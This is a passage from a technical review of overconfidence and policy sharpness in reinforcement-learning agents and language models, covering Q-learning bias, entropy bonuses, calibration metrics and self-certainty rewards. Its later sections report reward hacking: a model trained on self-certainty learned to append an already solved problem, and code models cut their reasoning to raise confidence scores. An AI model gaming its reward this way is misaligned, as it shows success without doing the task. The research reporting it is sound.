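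*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* tests this on a toy problem with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three started equally likely, one came to dominate in each of five runs. It was the first output in three runs, and each of the others in one. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the output that started most likely came to dominate in all five runs. An output whose probability falls far below one divided by the group size hardly ever appears in a group, so its probability has little chance of recovering.

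*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem that REINFORCE and GRPO both end up concentrating on one of several equally good actions. It also analyzes REINFORCE with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If training converges, the good actions keep their original proportions, so the penalty preserves the initial variety but doesn't add any.

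The simplest check for an arbitrary preference is to train again with different random seeds. If the preferred action changes from run to run while success stays the same, the preference isn't based on knowledge. With a single trained agent, an analyst can force it to take the other action and compare the returns. An arbitrary choice between equally good actions does no harm in familiar states, but as Charniak points out, an agent that always takes the same route when two are good sees fewer states in training and will encounter more unfamiliar ones later.

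### Noise that the maximum turns into value

Q-learning updates an action's value using the highest estimate in the next state. If the estimates are noisy, the highest one is likely to be too high.

Suppose $m$ actions all have the same true value, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.1 with equal probability. The maximum is too low only if every estimate is, which has a probability of $2^{-m}$. The average error of the maximum is therefore

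$$0.1\,(1-2^{-m}) - 0.1\cdot 2^{-m} = 0.1\,(1-2^{1-m})$$

The bias is 0.05 for two actions and 0.0875 for four, although each estimate is right on average. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $0.56\sigma$ for two actions, $1.03\sigma$ for four and $1.82\sigma$ for 18.

Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, state the general result for equally good actions with zero-mean errors $\epsilon_a$. By Jensen's inequality, the bias in the update's target is

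$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_a \epsilon_a\bigr] \ge \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}[\epsilon_a] = 0$$

The bias also accumulates, because each state's target includes the next state's inflated value. On a long chain of states with four such actions each and $\gamma = 0.9$, it would build up towards $0.9 \times 0.0875/(1-0.9)$, or about 0.79.

Overestimation that raises all action values by the same amount doesn't sharpen a softmax policy, but noise in the estimates can, because it creates gaps between actions. With four equally good actions and independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest estimate exceeds the second highest by about $0.73\sigma$ on average, and a greedy policy chooses the action with the highest estimate with probability 1.

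Some overvaluation corrects itself during training. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* notes that a nearly greedy agent tends to visit overvalued states, where new experience makes the estimates more accurate. An agent that has stopped learning doesn't correct its estimates, however often it returns to an overvalued state. In the logs, overvaluation shows up as a predicted value that stays above the discounted return the agent goes on to collect.

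One remedy is to replace the maximum with something softer. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* penalizes departures from a simple prior policy $\rho$, such as the uniform one. Written in terms of rewards, its estimate of the next state's value is

$$\tau \log \sum_{a'} \rho(a'|s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\tau}$$

The *softmax Bellman operator* is closely related to the soft update. It averages the action values, weighting each by its softmax probability. Suppose four actions are all truly worth 0.5, and their estimates are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The maximum is 0.600. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax average is 0.546 and the soft update gives 0.524.

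A plain average would give exactly 0.5 here, but only because the actions are equally good. If one were better, averaging would undervalue the state. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* therefore proposes starting with a high temperature and lowering it as experience accumulates. It argues that there is always an intermediate temperature that adds no bias, although the agent cannot determine which one.

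Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, prove that when the actions are equally good, the softmax average never overestimates more than the maximum does. They also used the softmax average in a DQN's update targets, leaving exploration unchanged, and the agent scored higher on all six Atari games they tried. The average score rose from 4,091 to 8,067 on Seaquest and from 197 to 8,868 on Asterix, a game known for severe overestimation. Too much softness lowered scores, however, and in a similar test with double DQN, a temperature of 1 cut the Seaquest score from 5,695 to 272.

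For robot-control tasks, Omura and colleagues use the opposite schedule. Their method starts close to the maximum, which speeds up learning, and moves towards the average value under the current policy, which reduces bias at the end. Adding this schedule to SAC, a standard algorithm, raised the average score across ten simulated movement tasks from 658 to 746. The two schedules rest on different assumptions about noise. Lowering the temperature makes sense if the estimates become reliable with experience, but a neural network's estimates can stay noisy throughout training.

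All these methods make the values more realistic. They don't make the final policy less sharp if the agent still chooses greedily.

### Why Q-learning can appear less sharp

In *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks*, the policy-gradient agents had the lower entropy during training. In the study's simplest experiment, two agents labeled images of handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. Both took a similar time to learn the task, but the policy-gradient agent avoided the labels 2, 7 and 8 for most of its training.

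The update rules explain the difference. After a correct guess, the policy-gradient agent raises the score of that label and lowers all the others. Pixel values are never negative, so this change carries over to other images. After a wrong guess, the agent changes nothing. A label that falls behind early therefore gets fewer chances to catch up. The Q-learning agent changes only the value of the label it guessed, and lowers that value after a mistake.

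The study's measure, *batch-entropy*, averages the action probabilities over all the images before computing entropy, which can hide how sharp a policy is. The study's Q-learning agent is greedy, so its entropy on any single image is zero. The policy-gradient agent's low batch-entropy is a useful warning that it neglects some actions, but the comparison doesn't show that the Q-learning agent was less certain of each choice.

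The same pattern appeared with DQN, PPO and a related policy-gradient method called A2C on larger tasks, including recommending songs and choosing advertisements. None of these agents used an entropy bonus, though many practical systems do.

### What an entropy bonus changes

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its options open. In *maximum-entropy* training, the bonus is part of the return:

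$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The agent then also values states in which it can afford to act randomly later on. A simpler version, common with PPO, adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective at each state the agent visits, without counting future entropy.

The bonus limits logit growth. The best policy under the maximum-entropy objective is a softmax over action values that include the future bonuses, with temperature $\alpha$. In the wedding example, the gap between the logits stops growing at $0.5/\alpha$, so the probability of "wedding" settles at 62% if $\alpha$ is 1 and at 99.3% if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Actions with exactly equal values end up equally likely.

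**This formula does not include the number of times the agent has visited a state.** Suppose an agent knows from a thousand visits to a state that its two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, so the choice matters little. In a state it has never seen, its network happens to output 1.0 and 0, with no basis for either value. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent takes the top action 73% of the time in the familiar state and 99.995% of the time in the unfamiliar one. Raising $\alpha$ flattens both distributions, but the one in the unfamiliar state remains sharper.

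### Top-token probability near 0.99

Language models choose among tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO and tracked the average probability of its most likely next token. That probability rose to about 0.99 on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. It reached only about 0.88 on a task that rewarded answers people would prefer.

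Huang and colleagues attribute the sharpness to the all-or-nothing rewards of the first two tasks, which encourage the model to settle on a single path to the answer. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. PPO made the model more accurate as well as sharper, raising accuracy from 51% to 57% on mathematics and from 3% to 64% on Countdown. A figure of 0.99 therefore shows that the model has nearly stopped exploring, but not whether its confidence is justified.

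Entropy bonuses help less here than in games. With an ordinary bonus, accuracy fell slightly on both tasks, to 56.6% and 63.2%. A game may have about ten actions, most of them harmless, but a language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given step. The bonus moves a little probability to each. If 0.1% of the probability at each step goes to tokens that would ruin the answer, the chance of avoiding them all is 97% over 32 tokens, 60% over 512 and about 0.03% over 8,192.

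The experiments fit this explanation. Mild bonuses improved accuracy when the limit on answer length was low, but on mathematics every bonus tested lowered accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown with a limit of 512 tokens, the strongest bonus cut accuracy from 64% to almost zero.

Huang and colleagues get better results by rewarding entropy only among plausible tokens. One version uses the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability, and gives no bonus when that set contains a single token. Accuracy rose to 58.3% on mathematics and 67.0% on Countdown, while the average top-token probability fell to about 0.92 and 0.9, respectively. The model's own probabilities determine which tokens count as plausible, so the bonus can't bring back a good option whose probability is already too low to be included.

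## Checking whether confidence goes with being right

A sharpness score is evidence of overconfidence only when someone compares it with how often the agent succeeds. This requires a list of states, a score and an outcome for each one, and a fair way to compare scores with outcomes.

### Collecting states and outcomes

The states should come from three groups: familiar states from the agent's normal play, held-out states that the agent can reach but normally avoids or did not train on, and unreachable states, which require a change to the environment.

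Witty and colleagues describe three ways to get a trained agent off its usual path. The analyst can let it play for a while and then force 10 or 20 random actions, start it from a position that a human player reached, or have it take over midway through another agent's game. Some of the resulting states may still be familiar from training, so the analyst should check for overlap.

In each state the analyst records the sharpness score, using one temperature throughout, and then an outcome. There are several options:

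- **Whether the top action was optimal.** This is the most direct outcome, but it requires knowing the right answer, as in the maze. If several actions are equally good, the analyst should add their probabilities together. An agent that splits evenly between two good moves is certain to move well, although its top-action probability is only 0.50.
- **The return the agent went on to collect.** This works wherever there is a reward, but it also depends on every later action.
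- **Whether the agent solved the episode.** This is easy to record but hard to compare with the probability of a single move. A policy that gives the right move 98% at each of six steps gets through all six without a slip only 89% of the time.

Finally, the analyst groups the cases by sharpness and compares each group's confidence with its success rate. Top-action probability can serve directly as the confidence. Because $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ is not a probability, the analyst can either use it only to rank cases, or measure the success rate at each level of KL in familiar states and use that rate to predict success in other states.

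### Calibration error and AUROC

A confidence score is *calibrated* if cases with a score of 0.8 turn out right 80% of the time. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The analyst sorts $N$ cases into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|a(B_m) - c(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $a(B_m)$ is the share of cases in the bin that were right and $c(B_m)$ is their average confidence. ECE counts too little confidence as an error too. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, therefore add *positive calibration error* (PCE), which includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

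AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The ten cases below are invented. Each is a maze state with one good move.

| Case (invented) | Kind of state | Top-action probability | Top action right? |
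|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | 0.98 | Yes |
| 2 | Familiar | 0.96 | Yes |
| 3 | Familiar | 0.94 | Yes |
| 4 | Familiar | 0.62 | Yes |
| 5 | Held-out | 0.95 | Yes |
| 6 | Held-out | 0.66 | Yes |
| 7 | Held-out | 0.58 | No |
| 8 | Unreachable | 0.97 | No |
| 9 | Unreachable | 0.90 | No |
| 10 | Unreachable | 0.54 | Yes |

Six cases have a probability of 0.9 or more. Their average confidence is 0.95, but only four are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.28. The other four cases have an average confidence of 0.60 and three are right, so accuracy exceeds confidence by 0.15. ECE is therefore $0.6 \times 0.28 + 0.4 \times 0.15$, or 0.23, and PCE is 0.17. For AUROC, the seven right cases and three wrong ones form 21 pairs, and the right case has the higher probability in 11 of them.

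| Cases included | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and held-out (1–7) | 0.04 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All ten | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

In the unreachable states, this agent's average confidence is 0.80, but it is right one time in three. Checking only the held-out states would have missed this, because its confidence there matches its accuracy almost perfectly.

Reporting both ECE and AUROC is useful because either can be good when the other is bad. A score of 0.70 for every case would have an ECE of zero here, since seven of the ten are right, but it would be useless for deciding which cases to trust. Halving every probability would leave AUROC unchanged but make the confidence badly wrong. A greedy policy has a top-action probability of 1 everywhere, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its ECE equals its error rate.

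ECE also depends on how the cases are binned. With all ten cases in a single bin, it falls from 0.23 to 0.11 because the underconfident cases partly cancel the overconfident ones. Ten cases are far too few for a real test. Even with 100 independent cases in a bin, a measured success rate of 70% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. States from the same episode tend to resemble each other, so a thousand states from ten episodes contain much less information than a thousand independent states.

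### Predicted and obtained return in Amidar

A value-based agent makes a prediction that an analyst can check without choosing a temperature. Witty and colleagues define *value estimate error* as the network's estimate of a state's value minus the return the agent gets from that state under its own policy:

$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

If the network estimates a return of 0.59 in the maze and the agent then goes back and forth until time runs out, the return is 0 and the error is 0.59. An accurate estimate isn't enough to show that an agent generalizes well, because the network could correctly estimate a low return for an agent that fails. The paper's definitions therefore also require the return to be close to the best possible.

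Total reward alone can mislead in the opposite way. An agent placed where no reward is available collects none, however well it plays. If its network predicts almost no reward there, the value estimate error is correctly small.

The Amidar experiments used a copy of the game in which the researchers could change one thing at a time. The board has 88 line segments and five enemies. To check that the altered games were still playable, the researchers trained a separate agent on each version. The table shows how much reward those agents collected compared with the original agent in the original game.

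| Change to the game | Reward of an agent trained on the changed game |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |
| Mark one to four segments as already traversed | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

For most of the changes, then, a low score by the original agent can't be explained by the game being much harder. The exception is removing enemies, where the agent trained on the changed version also did badly, so a low score by the original agent is weaker evidence that it failed to generalize.

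In one example, marking a single segment as already traversed cut the original agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though this left less of the level to complete. The agent did worst when more segments were marked or the player started elsewhere, often ending an episode without traversing any segments. Its value estimates were also most inflated under these conditions.

Value estimate error can be calculated only after the agent has played on, so it cannot serve as a warning at the time. The activations of the network's last layer might. Witty and colleagues compared these activations in test states with those in training states, and the agent did worst in the states whose activations were furthest from any in training. The value estimate did not reflect this distance.

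An agent given more varied training, with 50 random actions at the start of each episode, collected almost twice as much reward from human starting positions and in the altered games. Agents saved before training finished did slightly better in the altered games than fully trained agents, although they scored lower in the original game.

These results show overconfidence about returns, which is not the same as a sharp preference between actions. The agents chose greedily, and the study does not show whether the gaps between their action values were wide or narrow. An analyst could measure both overconfidence and sharpness by recording the error in the value estimates and the gaps between action values in the same states.

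### Why one network's entropy is not enough

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 each to moving up and moving left. It may have learned from a thousand visits that both moves are equally good, or it may never have seen anything like this state. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the entropy is 0.69 nats either way, and no other formula applied to these probabilities can tell the cases apart.

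Several networks trained separately can provide more information. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of their $K$ action distributions, then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}(p_k\|\bar{p})$$

The first term is the average entropy of the individual networks, and the second is their disagreement. If two networks each split evenly between up and left, the total is 0.69, and all of it comes from the first term. If one always goes up and the other always goes left, the total is still 0.69, but all of it comes from the second.

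Even disagreement between networks doesn't prove a lack of knowledge, since training can break a tie between actions differently in each run. Comparing action values helps identify these ties. If two networks both value up and left at 0.59, their estimates of the consequences match, even if their greedy choices differ.

Charpentier and colleagues tested four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to a DQN:

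- *Dropout* runs the same network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary.
- An *ensemble* measures how much separately trained networks vary.
- *Deep kernel learning* compares the network's internal representation of a state with a set of learned reference points. Its uncertainty grows as the state gets further from the training data.
- An *evidential network* estimates how much training evidence there is near a state and falls back on a vague default when there is little.

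The evidential network works like a weighted average of its prediction and a default value. Suppose the default is 0 and counts as one observation. A prediction of 0.59 backed by nine observations would become 0.53. The same prediction backed by a hundredth of an observation would become about 0.006, with a very wide range around it. An ordinary DQN would output 0.59 in both cases.

The researchers trained agents on three small control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They then replaced the observations with random noise and used AUROC to measure whether uncertainty was higher on the noise than in the normal environment. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected the change very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Only the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training, as it should when an agent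 gains experience.

Unlike in the invented example, AUROC here measures how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar states from familiar ones, not wrong actions from right ones. An agent can act well in an unfamiliar state, so an alarm that correctly detects novelty can still be a false warning of a bad action.

Pure noise is also an easy case, but a maze with the star on a new square looks almost the same as a training maze. The theoretical guarantees for the two successful methods concern inputs far from the training data. When Charpentier and colleagues tried milder changes, both methods' uncertainty estimates consistently rose as noise in the observations increased. Changes to the agent's actions were the hardest to detect, and none of the four methods has a guarantee for them.

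Deep kernel learning gives a single uncertainty estimate that combines the agent's ignorance with randomness in the environment. In a game with slippery floors, a high estimate could therefore mean that the agent needs more training, or that the uncertainty comes from random slipping, which no amount of training would reduce.

### Self-certainty in language models

For a language model, each token is an action, and a single answer can contain thousands of them. *Self-certainty* turns their sharpness into one number by averaging the reverse KL divergence from uniform over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

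$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\|p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution over its vocabulary at position $t$.

The direction of the KL divergence has a large effect when there are 150,000 tokens. If the top token's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the others shrink in proportion, each of the others becomes ten times less likely, so self-certainty rises by about 2.3. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another 2.3, and so on without limit, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ can never exceed about 11.9. Self-certainty can therefore keep rising long after the model's choice of token has stopped changing.

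Confidence can be useful for choosing between answers, or between parts of an answer. In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen and Llama models solve mathematics problems one reasoning step at a time. At each step, the model wrote two, four or eight possible continuations, and the system kept the one with the highest self-certainty. This matched or beat greedy decoding, and in several cases beat a majority vote over a similar number of complete answers. Two continuations per step were enough to see a benefit.

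Correct solutions had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the earliest steps. The researchers then gave one model 16 candidates per step on 100 problems and varied how long they kept selecting among them. Accuracy was highest when they selected only during the first few steps, and selecting at every step lowered it. They suggest that repeated selection over-optimized for confidence.

### What happens when self-certainty becomes the reward

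Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, went further and trained models to increase their self-certainty. Their method, Intuitor, replaces GRPO's usual reward for a correct answer with self-certainty, so it needs no answer key. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on mathematics problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO with correct answers | Intuitor |
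|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting program output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on code. Some of the gains came from better formatting and clearer output. A smaller model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense before Intuitor training, which raised its GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%. A model can't learn that much school mathematics from its own confidence, so this one presumably had much of the ability already.

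Zhao and colleagues found that a fixed scorer was easy to exploit. When the original model scored self-certainty, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers. Its reward rose while its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the scorer was updated along with the model. Self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better after Intuitor training than after GRPO.

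Later experiments show that an up-to-date scorer does not prevent collapse. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model using Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, its self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 and its policy entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028. Over the same period, its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 73.43% to zero.

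The collapse was smaller in another comparison in the same paper, where Intuitor's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. Stopping training early would preserve most of the gains, but Lu and colleagues used correct answers to choose the best checkpoint, and the method was meant to work without them.

They also construct a small example in which the same reward first helps and then does harm. A model chooses among a common wrong answer, the correct answer and a rare wrong answer. It then writes one more token, and it is most certain about that token after the rare wrong answer. The table shows how the model changes as training on self-certainty continues.

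| First choice | Certainty of the next token | Start | Peak accuracy | Later | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 0 | 80% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 2 | 19% | 52% | 25% | 1% |
| Rare wrong answer | 4 | 1% | 24% | 73% | 99% |

At first, probability moves mostly from the common wrong answer to the correct one. Once the common wrong answer has little probability left, the rare wrong answer becomes dominant. The reward favors the rare wrong answer from the start, but its initial probability is only 1%, so it has little effect on early accuracy. An analyst watching only the first part of training would see confidence and accuracy rise together.

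Lu and colleagues tried simple fixes. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most certain answers in each group of eight, and 0 to the rest, raised peak accuracy to 75.89%, but final accuracy was 6.14%. Randomly discarding some of the answers slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

The paper's own method, SIF, prevents a few extremely certain tokens from determining the outcome. It sorts each answer's tokens by certainty, compares ten sections of the sorted list with the same sections of other answers, and requires a win in at least eight. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SIF's final checkpoint averaged 45.3% across 12 benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for Intuitor's best checkpoint. But the reward still measures confidence, and the paper does not prove that SIF will remain stable in longer training.

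Programming models show a similar collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-certainty and three other confidence rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All four gave early gains, but by step 100 the average answer had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO with real test cases. Shorter answers earned higher certainty scores, so the models learned to skip the reasoning that hard problems require.

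Self-certainty training raised confidence in correct and incorrect programs alike. It also made the two harder to tell apart by confidence than after GRPO, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. The difference may come from the task, the model or how far training had gone. A confidence score that worked before training needs testing again afterwards, especially if training rewarded the score itself.

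### Overconfidence from verifiable rewards

Training with an answer key doesn't reward confidence directly, but it can still make a model overconfident. Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO and *verifiable rewards*, which a program assigns by checking the final answer. On a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence, based on its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. After training, its confidence hardly varied from one answer to another.

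Ma and colleagues explain this in two steps. The training objective for a question is the total probability of all correct answers:

$$J = \sum_{y\,\text{correct}} \pi(y|x)$$

$J$ does not reward the model for keeping several correct answers available, so the model can maximize $J$ by putting all the probability on one of them. The model's scores also vary smoothly with the input, so a very sharp distribution on one question stays sharp on similar ones. But the correct answer can change abruptly, as when the star moves to the other side of the agent, and the model is then confidently wrong.

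A policy that divides its probability among several correct answers also achieves $J = 1$, so the paper's formal claim that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single answer is too strong. The objective allows this collapse but doesn't require it, and it is the training dynamics described earlier that push the policy towards a single answer.

A second result is that adding a calibration penalty to the reward to fix overconfidence can partly oppose the training for accuracy. If an overconfident model's more confident answers tend to be right, making right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, while the penalty lowers it. However, the derivation treats the model's current accuracy as a fixed target. In practice, higher accuracy closes some of the gap between confidence and accuracy by itself.

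The proposed remedy, DCPO, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a number for its confidence. The answer's tokens are rewarded for correctness. The confidence tokens are rewarded for being close to a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's answers to the same question that were right.

For example, if six of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 after a right answer and 0.375 after a wrong one. The group's success rate makes the target less noisy, while the model learns from the individual result to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. Each reward changes only the probabilities of its own tokens, although both updates go through the same network.

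The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. RLCR is an earlier method that adds a calibration penalty to the ordinary reward.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| None beyond the original model | Stated by the model | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
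| GRPO | Stated by the model | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated by the model | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Stated by the model | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

After GRPO training, the ECE of the token probabilities fell because accuracy rose by more than 11 points. But PCE rose, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence of greater overconfidence. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so confidence also became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

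By the paper's formula, PCE is a part of ECE and can never be larger, but several PCE values in the table exceed the corresponding ECE values. The calculation must have used different weights or bins from the formula. The PCE values may still be comparable with each other, but not with the ECE values.

Ma and colleagues report that DCPO cut ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, a reduction of about 71%. The baseline for that figure is the original model's stated confidence, which has the worst ECE in the table. Compared with the GRPO model's token probabilities, the reduction is 48%. RLCR is almost as well calibrated as DCPO, so DCPO's main advantage over it is higher accuracy. When the researchers removed the separation between the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which supports their explanation.

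DCPO improves the model's estimate of its own reliability, but it does not aim to make the token probabilities less sharp. A model could state a confidence of 0.4 after choosing almost every token with near certainty, so testers should evaluate the stated confidence and the token probabilities separately.

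## Recognising an agent stuck in a loop

The calibration tests above need someone to judge each action right or wrong, but an overconfident agent in a maze may never do anything that looks like a clear mistake. It may instead walk back and forth between two squares, or keep pushing against a wall, until time runs out. The log shows only a timeout, which could also mean that the agent was lost, slow or waiting.

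### Why one return is enough

Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent is greedy and has no memory. The state then determines the action, and the two together determine the next state, so a single function $F$ describes the whole episode: $s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$. If the agent is in the same state at steps $i$ and $j$, then

$$s_{i+k} = s_{j+k} \quad \text{for every } k \ge 0$$

Whatever led the agent back the first time will lead it back again, without end.

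*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) gives the example of a robot that gets stuck between two cells because it always moves to the neighboring cell with the lowest "fear" value. Cell A has a value of 0.1 and its neighbors have 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot leaves A for the cell with 0.3. That cell's neighbors have 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so the robot goes back to A. Charniak found the same pattern in a trained Q-learner, whose top-rated move was up on one square and down on the square above it.

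A loop can also be a long circuit, or a single square if the agent's top action runs into a wall. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree-shaped environment in which a deterministic policy follows the same branch on every pass, so it finds only one of two possible goals.

In Charniak's maze, a greedy agent that has not reached the star after 24 moves will never reach it, even with the 76 moves left before the time limit. With the star in place, the agent has 24 squares to stand on, so after 24 moves it must have stood on some square twice and is stuck in a loop.

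The guarantee does not hold if the floor is slippery, if enemies move, or if the agent breaks ties at random. It also fails if the network has memory, because the agent can then return to the same square with different information and choose a different action.

### The maze experiment

Charniak tested his agents on ten games with new star positions and ran the whole experiment 20 times, so each test percentage below comes from 200 games. The Q-learner chose actions greedily in the test games, while REINFORCE sampled from its action probabilities.

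| Training games | Q-learning: training games completed | Q-learning: test games completed | REINFORCE: test games completed | REINFORCE: moves above the minimum | REINFORCE: trivially wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72% | 5% | 28% | 14.6 | 12% |
| 8 | 78% | 7% | 24% | 13.3 | 13% |
| 4 | 93% | 9% | 26% | 16.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 20% | 15.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 7% | 18% | 8.9 | 18% |

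Moves above the minimum are counted only for completed games. The last column shows the share of probability that the agent assigns to moves that can be ruled out from the four adjacent squares alone, such as a step into a wall. This share is about 22% for an untrained agent.

The Q-learner's few successes may have been accidents. The shortest route between two squares in this maze crosses, on average, 2.3 of the 23 other squares, so an agent heading for an old star position would run into the new star about 10% of the time.

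Almost all of the Q-learner's failures were loops, but this is a result of the setup rather than a discovery about the agent. No move in the maze is fatal, so a greedy agent without memory can only fail by looping.

The two-square loops probably formed around squares that held the star during training. Each training episode ended as soon as the agent reached the star, so the agent never learned what to do from that square. In a test game, the network's untrained output for that square moves the agent off it, and its well-trained output for the next square moves the agent back.

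REINFORCE did better than the other trained agent, but both reached the star far less often than an agent choosing uniformly among all four moves would. Such an agent would need about 56 moves on average and would reach the star within 100 moves in roughly 80% of games, a baseline Charniak doesn't report. REINFORCE could leave any loop because it sampled its moves, but its learned policy kept it away from the star most of the time.

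### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment changed both the learning method and the way the agent chose its actions. Separating their effects would take two more tests, one in which the Q-learner samples its actions and one in which REINFORCE always takes its most likely action. Charniak mentions the first in a footnote. He says sampling improved the Q-learner's results "greatly", but he gives no figures and set the experiments aside because of odd behavior he couldn't diagnose. He doesn't report the second test. The results therefore fit the idea that greedy choice causes the loops, but they don't show that policy-gradient methods generalize better.

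The network was a larger obstacle. Both learners used a single layer of weights, which adds the contributions of the agent's position and the star's position. A star in a given place therefore shifts the four scores by the same amounts wherever the agent stands, even though the right move depends on which side of the star the agent is on. When Charniak redrew the grid with the agent always at the center, the star's place in the picture was enough to indicate the right direction. REINFORCE then completed between 35% and 93% of the test games, depending on the number of training games.

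No published study appears to have run the two missing tests in this maze. The closest evidence comes from automated planning. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained networks to estimate the distance to the goal in problems such as delivering packages and collecting rewards on a grid. They then used the same learned values to choose moves greedily, both with no restriction and with a list of visited states that limited the choice to moves leading to unvisited ones.

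| Type of problem | Plain greedy | Greedy, avoiding visited states |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting rewards on a grid | 3 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Delivering packages by truck and plane | 0 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| All eight types | 209 of 269 | 243 of 269 |

Both runs used the same values, so the difference in their results shows the effect of the loops. Avoiding visited states solved 34 of the 60 problems on which plain greedy choice had failed. It didn't improve the values, though, and in the package problems the solutions were almost ten times as long as the best ones. In four of the eight problem types, plain greedy choice never looped and solved every problem.

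*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) tests policies that output probabilities, again in two ways. Sampling solved 81% of 220 problems, and taking the most likely unvisited option solved 87%. With a second training method, the figures were 79% and 88%. On the reward grids, sampling did better after the first kind of training (87% against 40%) but worse after the second (47% against 80%). This comparison doesn't isolate randomness either, because the deterministic agent also had a list of visited states.

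### How long an escape takes

An agent that samples its actions will eventually leave a loop if the way out has nonzero probability, but this can take longer than the episode lasts. Suppose that on every square in the loop, the agent takes the way out with probability $e$ and otherwise makes the move that continues the loop. Escape then takes $1/e$ steps on average, and the chance of escaping within $n$ steps is $1-(1-e)^n$. The table assumes four actions, two of which have zero probability.

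| Probability of the way out, $e$ | Average wait (steps) | Chance of escape within 100 steps | $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ | Gap between logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
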